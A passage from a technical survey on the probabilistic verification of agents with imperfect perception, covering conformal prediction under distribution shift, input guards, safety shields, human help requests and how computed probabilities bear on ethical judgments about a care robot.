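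For text, the weights are hard to obtain because nobody knows how probable a message is in either setting. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that this difficulty has held back the practical use of conformal methods under shift, including those for agents whose policy changes the data. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the weights from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a prompt's meaning. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, its method had better coverage than the standard one when the subject changed. But the model may still err at different rates on prompts with similar meanings.

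*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) needs no assumption about the type of shift. It fixes the weights in advance, for example by giving recent cases more weight, and bounds the resulting loss of coverage. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes the bound as follows:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − the sum of *w̃ᵢ* · *dᵢ* over all calibration cases

Here *w̃ᵢ* is the weight of case *i* divided by 1 plus the sum of all weights. The distance *dᵢ* is the total variation distance between the joint distributions before and after case *i* and the new case are swapped. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For exchangeable data, all the distances are 0 and the usual guarantee holds.

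Suppose 49 of 99 calibration messages came from a previous resident, with a distance of 0.3, and the other 50 came from the present one, with a distance of 0.02. With equal weights, the loss in coverage is at most 0.157, so a target of 90% guarantees only about 74%. If the old messages get a weight of 0.1, the loss is at most 0.044 and the guarantee is about 86%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* states that the theorem holds for data with any joint distribution. The theorem is a good reason to give old data less weight, but because nobody knows the distances, it gives a guaranteed number only if we assume a limit on the shift.

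*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) starts from such a limit. Its prediction sets have almost exactly the target coverage for every new distribution within a chosen distance of the old one, and the paper proposes ways to estimate how large future shifts will be. With total variation as the distance, a developer who wants 90% coverage under a shift of at most 0.05 calibrates for 95%. If the shift could be 0.10 or more, the target reaches 100% and the sets must include every label.

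The delivery translator shows how much calibration data this can require. Its success rate is the coverage of its prediction sets, which fell from about 95% to 79.5%. Other distance measures, such as the commonly used Kullback-Leibler divergence, can still give finite sets after such a drop. Under that measure, the drop implies a distance of at least 0.148. To keep 95% coverage under every shift of that size, the developer would have to calibrate for about 99.9%. That takes at least 999 calibration commands instead of 200, and the translator would ask the user many more questions. Sundarsingh and colleagues name such a method as future work. It would also require knowing the size of the shift beforehand.

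A different approach corrects the cutoff during use. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, study a rule that gives more weight to past prompts similar to the current one, relies on recent prompts if none are similar, and adjusts its error level as results come in. They prove that the adjustment controls the long-run rate of violations whatever the weights. The weights can improve the results in particular periods, but the long-run rate doesn't show whether they do. Their bound for a fixed error level includes an unknown constant. In experiments, the competing method DtACI matched or beat their rule in most settings.

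This kind of adjustment requires the system to find out which of its answers were wrong. The care robot might not learn that it missed a call for help until a relative visits. The long-run error rate can also look acceptable even if the errors are concentrated in the week after a change, when the resident most needs the robot to be right.

### Whether a conditional guarantee is enough

Every guarantee in this field depends on a condition about the data. One view is that this is acceptable, as it is elsewhere in engineering. For example, a bridge's load limit is useful even though a heavier truck might come. An operator can use a computed probability to see what follows if the measured rates apply, and other people can check whether they do. The condition can also become a rule of use, as when an airport allows the taxiing system only in daylight. Demanding protection against every possible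 shift leads to prediction sets that contain every answer.

The condition is also sometimes easy to check. An airport could photograph a snowy taxiway, measure where the plane was in each image, and build a new confusion matrix within days. The developer would then replace the old rates and rerun the checker, without changing the rest of the model.

The objection is that the assumption of representative data is the one most likely to be false, and often the hardest to test. Collecting 100 falls from a resident who falls once a month would take more than eight years. A developer can pool falls from many homes, but then has to assume that the homes are alike, which is what needs checking. Staged falls are quicker to collect, but actors may not fall like frail people. The delivery translator also shows that a system can leave its calibrated range without any visible sign. People may also drop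 the condition when they quote the result, and write "0.0067" instead of "0.0067 if the falls are like those in our test".

The objection is stronger for the care robot than for the aircraft, because labeled falls are rare and the resident's life changes. The comparison with a bridge also fits the robot less well, since a driver can weigh a truck but nothing in the flat measures whether the data are representative. A more specific condition would help, such as "at most 0.0067, provided that no more than 10% of falls happen at night and the classifier misses no more than 40% of those and 1 in 15 of the rest." A family could check the share of falls at night by keeping a diary, but checking the miss rates would still require labeled images from that flat.

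## Lowering the risk with guards, shields and requests for help

If a Markov model shows that an agent's risk is too high, the developer can lower it without a better classifier. The agent can discard doubtful images, act more cautiously when the classifier is unreliable, refuse actions that might be unsafe, or ask a person for help. The developer can add any of these changes to the model and compute how much it lowers the risk and how much it hinders the agent's task.

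### Rejecting doubtful images

A guard checks each input before the agent uses the classifier's output. Păsăreanu and colleagues built one for TaxiNet by running the network on 5,554 images and using decision-tree learning to find rules about neuron values that go with bad estimates. One rule, with eight conditions, matched 755 images, and the network was off by more than 1 meter or more than 5 degrees on all of them. The guard rejects any image that matches one of the rules that matched the most images.

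Of the 11,108 images behind the confusion matrices, 82.1% passed the guard. The network read the heading correctly in 76% of the images that passed, compared with 70.0% of all images. For position, the figures were 65.8% and 62.4%. Among the rejected images, the network got only 42% of the headings right. But the guard misses most errors, including 2,190 of the 3,333 wrong headings.

In the PRISM model, the guard is one extra command at the start of each control step, written here with more descriptive variable names:

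```
[] step=0 & rejected<10 -> 9125/11108:(step'=1)&(rejected'=0)
                         + 1983/11108:(rejected'=rejected+1);
```

With probability 0.821 the image passes and the step continues. Otherwise the counter `rejected` goes up by 1 and the camera takes another image. After 10 rejections in a row, the plane aborts. The only other change to the model is that the estimates now come from confusion matrices for the images that passed.

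The guard lowers the computed risk far more than it raises accuracy. Without it, a plane that starts centered and straight exceeds the heading limit within two control steps with probability 0.0098. With the guard's new matrices, the probability is 0.0043. Most of the risk came from two needless right turns in a row. The guard makes the second turn about half as likely, because the network reads a plane pointing right as pointing left in only 4.8% of the images that pass the guard, down from 10.7%.

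A guard that rejected every image would reduce the computed risk to 0, because a plane that aborts never breaks a limit. The developer must therefore also compute the probability that the plane aborts, with the query `P=? [ F rejected=10 ]`. In this model, the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, and the probability of such a run occurring within 30 steps is roughly one in a million.

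That figure is calculated as if each new image had an independent chance of passing. If the guard rejects an image because the taxiway is dark, it will probably reject the next one too. If rejections always repeated, the plane would abort at its first step in 18% of runs. In the model, the plane also stays where it is while the camera retries, and the pass rate is the same for every state, although 95% of images passed when the plane pointed left and only 79% when it pointed straight. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using a separate rate for each state for more precision.

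### Choosing the controller with the errors in mind

The guard discards the images it rejects. DeepDECS, a method Calinescu and colleagues published in 2024, keeps them and lets the controller treat them differently from those that pass. It runs one or more checks alongside the network. One check passes an input if the network's confidence, corrected to better match its real accuracy, is at least 0.8. Another passes an input if no small change to it would alter the label.

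Each combination of check results has its own confusion matrix. The developer supplies a Markov model of the agent with perfect perception, and a program adds the measured errors and the check results to it. The controller's probabilities of taking each action for each label and check result are unknowns. A search tries many values for these probabilities, runs PRISM on each resulting controller, discards any that break a requirement, and keeps those with the best trade-offs among the remaining goals.

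Their first case study is a simulated robot that travels between waypoints. With probability 0.8 another moving machine is nearby, and with probability 0.25 that machine is on a collision course. A network predicts whether the machine is on a collision course, and the robot either goes on or waits 5 seconds and looks again. The robot must avoid a collision with probability at least 0.9, and the designers also want short journeys.

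The published counts cover 49,000 test situations, of which 5,621 were collision courses. The network missed 533 of them, but it was confident in only 180 of those misses. The following results for one leg of the journey use these counts and the model's probabilities and times:

| Rule | No collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Wait only if the network confidently predicts a collision | 0.869 | 10.8 s |
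| Wait if the network predicts a collision | 0.972 | 12.3 s |
| Wait unless the network confidently predicts no collision | 0.988 | 14.0 s |
| Ignore confidence; also wait on 83% of "no collision" predictions, chosen at random | 0.988 | 22.6 s |

The first rule breaks the requirement. The last two are equally safe, but the robot without the confidence check takes 60% longer because it cannot identify which predictions need a second look.

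The second case study concerns cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. A network uses eye movements, heart rate and other data to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the controller picks any combination of a light, a sound and a vibration. The designers defined scales for risk and for nuisance to the driver. Over a 45-minute trip, total risk must stay below 100 and total nuisance below 6,000, and both should be as low as possible. The data came from people in a driving simulator. There were too many possible controllers to try them all, so a genetic algorithm searched for five hours on five processors.

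An earlier version of the article, by Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022), *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, gives the average distance between the best trade-offs possible with a perfect classifier and the nearest ones that DeepDECS found. Smaller is better, and the two columns have different scales:

| Checks used | Robot | Driver alerts |
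|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300 |
| Confidence | 0.14 | 48 |
| Robustness to small changes | 0.13 | 78 |
| Both | 0.11 | 41 |

Most of the gain comes from the first check. Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check can never make the best controller worse, since the search includes controllers that ignore it. The proof assumes the measured rates are exact. But each added check splits the test data into smaller groups, which makes the rates less certain, and DeepDECS doesn't report uncertainty intervals for them.

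Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers as if the network were always right. The actual results of these controllers differed considerably from the computed ones, and in the driver study even the computed results broke the limits. When the researchers ran the DeepDECS controllers for the robot in a simulator, the results came closer to the predictions as the journeys grew from 100 to 10,000 waypoints. The network's test data came from the same simulator, so this confirms the calculation but doesn't show how the controllers would do elsewhere. The researchers name unrepresentative test data as a main limitation, and give the example of a vision system trained in summer and then used in snow.

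### Blocking actions that might be unsafe

A shield is a program that blocks an agent's chosen actions before they are executed if they are too risky. If the agent knows its true state, a model checker can work out in advance which actions to allow in each state. For such an agent, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that if every allowed action leaves a probability of at most λ of reaching an unsafe state, the risk over *n* steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.01 and 20 steps, the bound is 0.18. It assumes that the agent never reaches a state in which the shield blocks every action.

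One shield uses conformal prediction to protect an agent that sees its state only through a classifier. The classifier returns a set of possible states, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. A distribution shift caused by the agent's policy can break the resulting guarantee.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, by Scarbro and Mangal (2026), avoids this problem by using error rates for each true state. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see directly. The agent keeps a belief, here a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and classifier output. Scarbro and Mangal put Clopper-Pearson intervals on the classifier's error rates, so many beliefs are consistent with the same outputs. Their shield tracks a range that contains all of these beliefs, and allows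 an action only if the probability that it is safe reaches a chosen threshold under every belief in the range.

They illustrate the update with two states, where the true state doesn't change and one action is safe only in state 1. At first, the probability of state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The classifier then gives a report that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest new probability of state 1 combines the lowest old belief with the error rates that favor state 2:

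0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) = 0.28/0.52 ≈ 0.538

The highest combines the opposite ends of the ranges:

0.6 · 0.9 / (0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.2) = 0.54/0.62 ≈ 0.871

If the threshold is 0.6, the shield blocks the action because the probability that it is safe could be as low as 0.538. A shield that used the midpoint of each range would compute 0.727 and allow it. If the classifier repeats its report, the lower limit rises to 0.671 and the interval shield also allows the action. This calculation treats the second report as independent evidence. If poor light caused both reports, the second adds little, and the shield allows the action too early.

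They tested the shield on four simulated tasks. In TaxiNet, the plane has to stay within its limits, with error rates from the real network. In the others, an agent avoids obstacles on a grid, balances a pole on a cart, or crosses a grid without running out of fuel. A learned controller proposed actions, and the shield replaced each blocked action with a random allowed one. The table compares three shields, each at the threshold with the fewest failures in 200 runs. The first tracks the full range of beliefs, the second only one belief from the measured rates, and the third a sample of 500 possible beliefs. Each cell gives the share of runs that failed and the share that got stuck:

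| Task | States | Possible reports | Full range | One belief | Sampled beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 | 16 | 25.5% / 21.5% | 35.5% / 15.5% | 26.5% / 26.5% |
| Obstacles | 50 | 3 | 5.5% / 80.5% | 16% / 52.5% | 8.5% / 86% |
| Pole | 82 | 82 | too slow | 1.5% / 0% | 0.5% / 0% |
| Fuel | 344 | 29 | too slow | 0% / 84% | 0% / 100% |

The full-range shield had fewer failures than the one-belief shield on both tasks it could handle, but more runs got stuck. In the obstacle task, 50 states produce only three different reports, so the agent rarely knows where it is and the shield stops it four times out of five. On TaxiNet, 63% of runs finished safely under the one-belief shield with a slightly lower threshold, compared with 53% under the full-range shield. The pole task hardly needs a careful shield, because each report almost identifies the state.

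The full-range shield is slow because it has to solve a separate optimization problem for each limit of the range after every report. On TaxiNet, this took 83 milliseconds per step, compared with 21 for the sampled beliefs and about 0.01 for a single belief. The full-range shield was already impractical with 82 states. Sampling works on all four tasks, but it can miss the worst belief, so it has no guarantee.

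The guarantee for the full range is also weak over long runs. In these tasks, a safe action always leads to another safe state, so with threshold β the probability of staying safe for *H* steps is at least β^*H*. For β = 0.95 and the 20 steps of TaxiNet, this bound is 0.36, while 66% of the runs avoided failure. For β = 0.9, the bound is 0.12, while 74.5% avoided failure.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shield with the conformal one, using simulated taxiing images and assuming no shift. At a confidence level of 99.5%, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. At 95%, it never got stuck but failed in 75%. The full-range shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. A conformal shield probably blocks so much because it uses only the latest image and ignores how likely each state in its set is.

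### Asking a person

A taxiing plane that gets stuck can stop and hand control to a pilot. The care robot has no such safe default, because if the resident is on the floor, doing nothing may be the worst choice. It can ask a person to look at the camera image, but the model should then also include the time that person takes and the mistakes they make.

Suppose the robot asks a person to check an image before it calls an ambulance. It checks for falls once a minute and wrongly reports one in 2% of checks, so it sends about 29 needless requests a day. If the resident falls once a month, that is roughly 860 false requests for each real fall. Someone who covers 50 homes gets about one request a minute. If that person misjudges 2% of images, needless ambulance calls drop from 29 a day to about four a week.

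The person may also dismiss a real fall, here with probability 0.02. The classifier misses 10% of falls in each check. If its errors are independent and the person judges every new image afresh, the robot makes no call within three checks with probability (0.1 + 0.9 · 0.02)³ ≈ 0.0016, well within the limit of 0.01. But people, like classifiers, can repeat their errors. If the person sticks to the first judgment, the probability is 0.001 + 0.999 · 0.02 ≈ 0.021, which is above the limit.

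Asking a person only about doubtful cases reduces the number of requests, but the person can then correct only the errors that the agent's checks catch. If someone correctly read the heading in every image that TaxiNet's guard rejects, the share of wrong headings would fall only from 30% to about 20%. Better checks can reduce requests without this drawback. For example, a second language model cut the share of ConformalNL2LTL's formulas that needed help from 30% to almost none.

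Fatigue limits how much an agent can delegate. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) includes a Markov model of a person who steers a drone's cameras. The chance of a good image depends on the operator's skill, on whether the workload is high or low, and on a counter that represents fatigue and stops rising at a fixed value. A similar counter can go into the robot's model, with one command for each request:

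```
[ask] true -> 0.02+0.001*k:(wrong'=true)&(k'=min(k+1,180))
            + 0.98-0.001*k:(wrong'=false)&(k'=min(k+1,180));
```

Here the person misjudges 2% of cases at the start of a shift and 0.1 percentage points more after each request, up to 20%. To see the effect, suppose a service handles 1,000 messages per shift. Its translator gets 100 of them wrong, and the service sends the most doubtful ones to one person. With made-up figures for how well the translator recognizes its own doubtful answers, the errors per shift are:

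| Messages sent to the person | Translator's errors in the rest | Total errors, person always errs 2% of the time | Total errors, person tires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 67 | 68 | 69 |
| 100 | 45 | 47 | 52 |
| 200 | 24 | 28 | 48 |
| 400 | 12 | 20 | 76 |

If the person's error rate is constant, sending them more messages always helps. With fatigue, the total is lowest at around 200 messages and then rises, because the person is tired and the translator already had most of the additional messages right. The best share of messages to send depends on how quickly the person tires, which the developer would have to measure, for example by mixing cases with known answers into the person's work.

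Other researchers have designed controllers that account for the operator. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes work that combines a Markov chain of an operator with an MDP of a drone and computes a controller for the pair. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks* (2018) proposes a system that gives the operator more tasks when their success rate is high, and assumes that the assignments affect the operator's performance.

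The person may also not answer, so the care robot needs a rule for unanswered requests. In *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014), for example, whether an operator grants a request for attention depends on workload. The safest rule for the resident is to call an ambulance. If the person misses one request in ten, this rule sends about three needless ambulances a day, more than five times as many as the person's own misjudgments do.

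## What a computed probability says about ethical behavior

The calculations so far produce results such as "after a fall, the robot fails to call for help within three checks with probability at most 0.0055". This shows that the robot treats its resident acceptably only if the labels used in the calculation are right, the model leaves out no serious wrong, and a failure rate of this size is tolerable. Each of these assumptions is open to objection.

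### Labels that people disagree about

An error rate measures how often a model's output differs from the labels people assigned, and people disagree more often about distress, consent or harm than about whether a resident is on the floor. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot responses to people in serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

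Disagreement between clinicians limits how small an error rate a developer can measure. Suppose two clinicians label the care robot's messages for distress, their mistakes are independent, and they agree 75% of the time. If each is right with probability *a*, they agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which equals 0.75 when *a* is about 0.85. A perfect translator would then still disagree with one clinician's labels on about 15% of messages, and a developer who entered that rate into PRISM would overstate the risk. A translator trained on one clinician's labels may instead copy that clinician's mistakes, which makes its measured error rate too low.

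This calculation assumes that every message has a correct label and that the clinicians sometimes fail to choose it. But for some predicates, people disagree about the concept itself. Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, point out that the right to privacy is open to different interpretations, and they express the basic principles of several theories in formal logic. Two labelers who hold different theories could each apply their own correctly and still disagree.

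Noisy labels can still carry information. If the three clinicians' mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 94% of the time. But if the clinicians disagree about the concept, a majority vote hides the disagreement, so the developer should compute the risk separately for each labeler or theory and report the range. If the error rate is 8% by one clinician's labels and 20% by another's, readers can see how much the result depends on the definition of distress.

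### Who bears the errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between people. *Machine learning for the recognition of emotion in the speech of couples* (2019) describes a program for recognizing the emotions that human coders had heard in therapy sessions. For one couple, it recognized two of the emotions with probabilities of 0.87 and 0.82 in the man's speech, but 0.75 and 0.68 in the woman's. One couple is no evidence about men and women in general, but a care robot that used this program would misunderstand one of these two people more often than the other.

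Errors can also fall mainly on the people who most need a good answer. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* used 79 ordinary prompts and 79 that expressed psychotic symptoms. With the free version of ChatGPT, the psychotic prompts were about 26 times more likely to get an inappropriate reply, with a 95% interval of 12 to 54. (The figure appears to be a ratio of odds.)

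Suppose a company installs the care robot in 100 homes with equal numbers of falls, and the average probability of an unanswered fall is 0.0055. Every home could have this risk, or 95 homes could have a risk of 0.001 and five homes, perhaps with dark hallways, a risk of 0.091. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, those five families would suffer about 83% of the unanswered falls.

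The developer can add the type of home to the model, as with day and night, and have the checker return the risk in the worst type. This requires knowing which groups matter and having enough data on each. Suppose the 100 test falls are split evenly over five types of home and the classifier missed 2 of the 20 in one type. The measured miss rate for that type is still 10%, but its 95% upper limit is 0.317. The upper bound on the probability of three independent misses in a row rises to 0.032, so the developer can no longer show that the robot meets its requirement in those homes.

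### Small probabilities and many people

Even a 0.001 probability that the robot leaves a fall unanswered means about ten unanswered falls in 10,000, and the chance that it answers all 10,000 is less than 1 in 20,000. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07%, or 700 per million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts the total number of users at risk in the hundreds of thousands each week.

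Multiplying these figures by a test score does not give the number of failures. OpenAI's updated model behaved as desired in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad responses and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It also notes that for such rare events, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

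The usual reply to the objection from large numbers is that the alternative may be worse. A resident who lives alone without a robot may lie on the floor for hours, and human carers miss things too. Ten unanswered falls in 10,000 could be a great improvement. This is a good argument for using the robot, but it is a comparison, so it also requires a figure for the alternative.

The number of robots installed also affects who is responsible for a missed fall. A robot that misses a fall acts on a false belief, which would usually excuse a person. A company that installs thousands of robots knows beforehand that some falls will go unanswered, but not which residents will be affected. Whether it wrongs those residents probably depends on what it told them, whether they agreed, and whether it could have lowered the risk at a reasonable cost.

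### Facts without a predicate

The model checker can detect only ethical violations that its variables can express. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule required the robot to call emergency support within four minutes if a person was on the floor, but prohibited the call if the person did not assent, to respect their autonomy.

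An unconscious person cannot assent, so under this rule the robot would never call on behalf of an unresponsive person. A logic tool found the problem by checking the rules against the robot's purpose. The fix added a predicate for whether the person is responsive, so that the ban on calling applies only to people who can answer and do not assent.

Suppose 5% of falls leave the resident unresponsive. In 10,000 falls, the robot with the old rule would leave the resident without help 500 times, and a checker that computed how often the robot breaks the rule would count none of them. The new predicate lets the model count these cases, but the proposed robot detects them by asking "Are you okay?" and using a neural network to check for a response, and the network can be wrong. Calinescu and colleagues take the robot's readings as given when they check compliance. Their verification can find,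 for example, that a robot calls too late because it finishes fetching ingredients before it responds to a fall, but it does not account for the network's errors.

The example also supports a reply to the objection, because a systematic check found the missing fact before anyone used the robot. The check found it only because someone had written down that the robot must be able to get help for a fallen person. Such a check cannot reveal a purpose that nobody recorded. Calinescu and colleagues describe determining when a set of rules is sufficient as an open challenge, and Dennis and Fisher warn that a system may fail to reflect people's values even after they have approved its rules.

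### How theories of risk use a probability

Even with perfect labels and no missing facts, someone has to choose between options with different risks. When the care robot called for help after one report of a fall, the chance of at least one needless ambulance in an hour was 0.70, and the chance of no call within three checks of a fall was 0.001. When it waited for two reports in a row, these chances were 0.02 and 0.11. Ethical theories differ on which rule is better.

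An expected-value planner multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose an unanswered fall is as bad as *w* needless ambulances. In an hour that ends with a fall, calling after one report sends about 1.2 needless ambulances on average, while waiting for two reports sends 0.02. Calling after one report is better if *w* is above about 11. If the resident falls once a month, *w* has to be above about 7,800, because many more needless ambulances come between falls.

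The method gives no answer without *w*. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) present the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection that a holiday in Hawaii is worth more than an apple, but nobody can say how much more, and offering 1,001 apples instead of 1,000 may not make the apples more tempting. Their later paper adds that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which few people would accept.

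Other planners use constraints, which forbid certain outcomes. A rule against any chance of an unanswered fall would forbid every robot with an imperfect classifier. The usual solution is to allow a small probability, for example with a PCTL requirement such as P<0.01. Under this limit on unanswered falls, the robot may call after one report but may not wait for a second.

According to the 2023 paper, the right limit is open for debate, and if it depends on the benefits of an action, the approach could become a complicated form of expected value. As with the shields, a limit on single actions also lets risk build up over a long run: ten actions with a risk of 0.009 each have a combined risk of about 0.086. Several constraints together may rule out every option. For example, if the developer also limits the chance of a needless ambulance call to 0.05 per hour, neither of the robot's rules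 is allowed.

Hansson's alternative is hypothetical retrospection. The decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the choice was defensible, given what they knew when they made it. Suppose someone can either have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday. If they toss and lose, they can still defend the choice because the chance of winning was good, but if they take the apple, they must admit they passed up a good chance of something much better.

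The 2023 paper turns this into an algorithm. Each possible outcome supplies an argument for the action that led to it. An outcome of another action defeats that argument if it does not break a moral principle that the first outcome breaks, and if the first action was more likely than the other action to break that principle. The algorithm chooses the action with the lowest total probability of outcomes whose arguments are defeated.

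The test case is a library system that could recommend a book to a student the night before a test. The system identifies the book as useful because all the other students borrowed it, so recommending it would misuse their data. A recommendation is assumed to raise the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54, and the others find out with probability 0.05. If only passing counts, the system recommends the book. If the others' finding out is five times as bad as passing is good, recommending has an expected value of 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, slightly below the 0.3 for not recommending, so the system makes no recommendation. It also makes none if passing counts and a rule forbids misusing data. Every outcome of recommending is then indefensible, while not recommending is indefensible only if the student fails, which has probability 0.7.

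Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extend the method to sequences of actions in an MDP. They call the probability of indefensible outcomes, added up over the moral theories in use, "non-acceptability". Their case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbor Carla. He has a 0.6 chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin, and Carla's chance is 0.1 if he takes hers. The planner's choice depends on how the theories rank:

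| Theories | Planner's choice | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare rank equally | steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare comes first | wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare comes first | steal | 0 |
| Equal rank, plus a rule against stealing | steal | 0.237 |

A plan with a non-acceptability of 0 can still harm someone. When Carla comes first, Hal almost certainly dies, but none of the planner's other options ranked higher. The rule against stealing probably adds so little because Hal usually dies before he can steal anything. The problem has only 286 combinations of state and time, and the computation the method needs is likely to grow exponentially, so Kolker and colleagues recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

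The same reasoning applies to the care robot in an hour that ends with a fall. If needless ambulances and unanswered falls rank equally, calling after one report has a non-acceptability of 0.70 and waiting for two reports has 0.11, so the robot waits. If unanswered falls rank first, calling after one report has a non-acceptability of 0. The method does not weigh how bad each outcome is, so the result here depends on the ranking.

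Fuzzy logic computes degrees of truth instead of probabilities. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) models a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. Expert rules rate the risk as low, medium or high from the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition, and the robot accepts the refusal, tries again later or tries again at once. In one check, "severity is high" was true to degree 0.9 and "mental condition is bad" to degree 0.8. The model multiplies the smaller value by the rule's certainty of 0.9, so "risk is high" was true to degree 0.72, which passed the experts' threshold of 0.70. A second check, on whether to try again later, gave 0.64 and failed.

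Nobody can test the 0.72 by counting patients, because it is not the share of such patients who come to harm. The comparison with the experts' rules was still useful, because it showed that the model had no variable for the long-term consequences of refusing the medicine.

### What published case studies compute

No published study appears to compute the probability of an ethical wrong from measured perception or translation errors. The insulin and library cases and the 2015 study of the robot on a grid compute an ethical quantity, but from assumed probabilities. The 2016 proof about the unmanned aircraft uses no probabilities. The studies of taxiing planes and braking cars use measured error rates, but their requirements concern safety.

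Work on care robots has the same gap. Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks*, use probabilistic model checking to predict where a person will walk. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) computes the probability of reaching a safety-critical or goal state. Outside care, *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) uses PRISM to analyze a farm robot's perception, also for safety.

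The closest case is in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025). A robot arm helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat, while a neural classifier classifies the person as "ok" or "not ok" with the dressing. A Markov chain is used to compute the probability of recognizing each state correctly from the classifier's accuracy. A second model uses these probabilities to choose between slow and fast dressing so that the session is least likely to fail.

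A session fails if the robot cannot pick up the coat, or if a first attempt goes wrong and the person refuses another. The model therefore treats a refusal and a failed pickup as the same kind of failure. It also counts a session as a success if the robot quickly dresses someone who is not ok. A developer could add a variable `fast` and compute the probability of that event with `Pmin=? [ F (!ok & fast) ]`. A robot that always dressed people slowly would bring this probability to 0, so the developer would also need to limit the session's length, because long sessions can themselves cause distress.

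A full case study would also need several people to label whether the user is ok, a published figure for how often the labelers agree, and separate error rates for different groups of users. It would then need to compare the computed probability with what happens in actual sessions.

### A claim that someone can check

A regulator, court or ethics board that has to judge a computed probability can ask the developer to write the claim as one sentence that names the property, the bound, the confidence, the data, the conditions and an expiry date. For the care robot, the sentence might be:

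> After a fall, the probability that the robot fails to call for help within three checks is at most 0.0055, with 95% confidence, based on 100 randomly chosen falls in similar homes. This bound assumes that misses in successive images are independent and that the miss rate stays the same. It applies for one year or until the classifier, the camera or the resident's health changes.

Each part of the sentence raises its own question:

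1. Is the property about facts or about the robot's beliefs, and what does it leave out? This one concerns real falls, but it doesn't cover needless ambulances or a resident who is ill in bed.
2. Is the bound tolerable? It allows about 55 unanswered falls in 10,000, and the limit of 0.01 allows 100. The judge has to decide whether that is acceptable, and can ask whether the developer rejected a safer design and why.
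3. What does the confidence cover? It concerns only chance in the test, and it no longer holds if the developer kept testing until the result looked good.
4. Where do the data come from? Real falls support the claim better than staged ones, and the judge needs to know who labeled them, how often the labelers agreed, and whether the test included people like this resident.
5. Are the conditions true? The table below shows how much depends on them.
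6. When does the claim expire, and who will notice if it fails earlier?

| Assumptions | Probability of no call | Unanswered falls in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of exactly 10%, independent misses | 0.001 | 10 |
| Upper limit from 100 test falls, independent misses | 0.0055 | 55 |
| Half of all falls at night, with the day and night miss rates from the earlier example | 0.032 | 320 |
| Miss rate of 10%, and every miss repeats | 0.1 | 1,000 |

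The first two rows differ only in whether the developer allows for chance in the test. The claim doesn't cover the last two rows because they break a condition it states. A judge who heard only "at most 55 in 10,000" could be wrong by a factor of six if half the falls happened at night, and by a factor of 18 if the classifier repeated its mistakes.

The operator can also use the claim to decide when to withdraw it. If the probability is 0.0055, the robots would leave an average of about 5.5 of the first 1,000 falls unanswered, with only about a 2.5% chance of leaving 11 or more. If the true probability were 0.032, they would leave about 32 unanswered. The operator could therefore promise to withdraw the claim and retest the classifier as soon as 11 of the first 1,000 falls have gone unanswered. To do this, it has to learn about falls its robots missed, for example by regularly asking residents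 and relatives.
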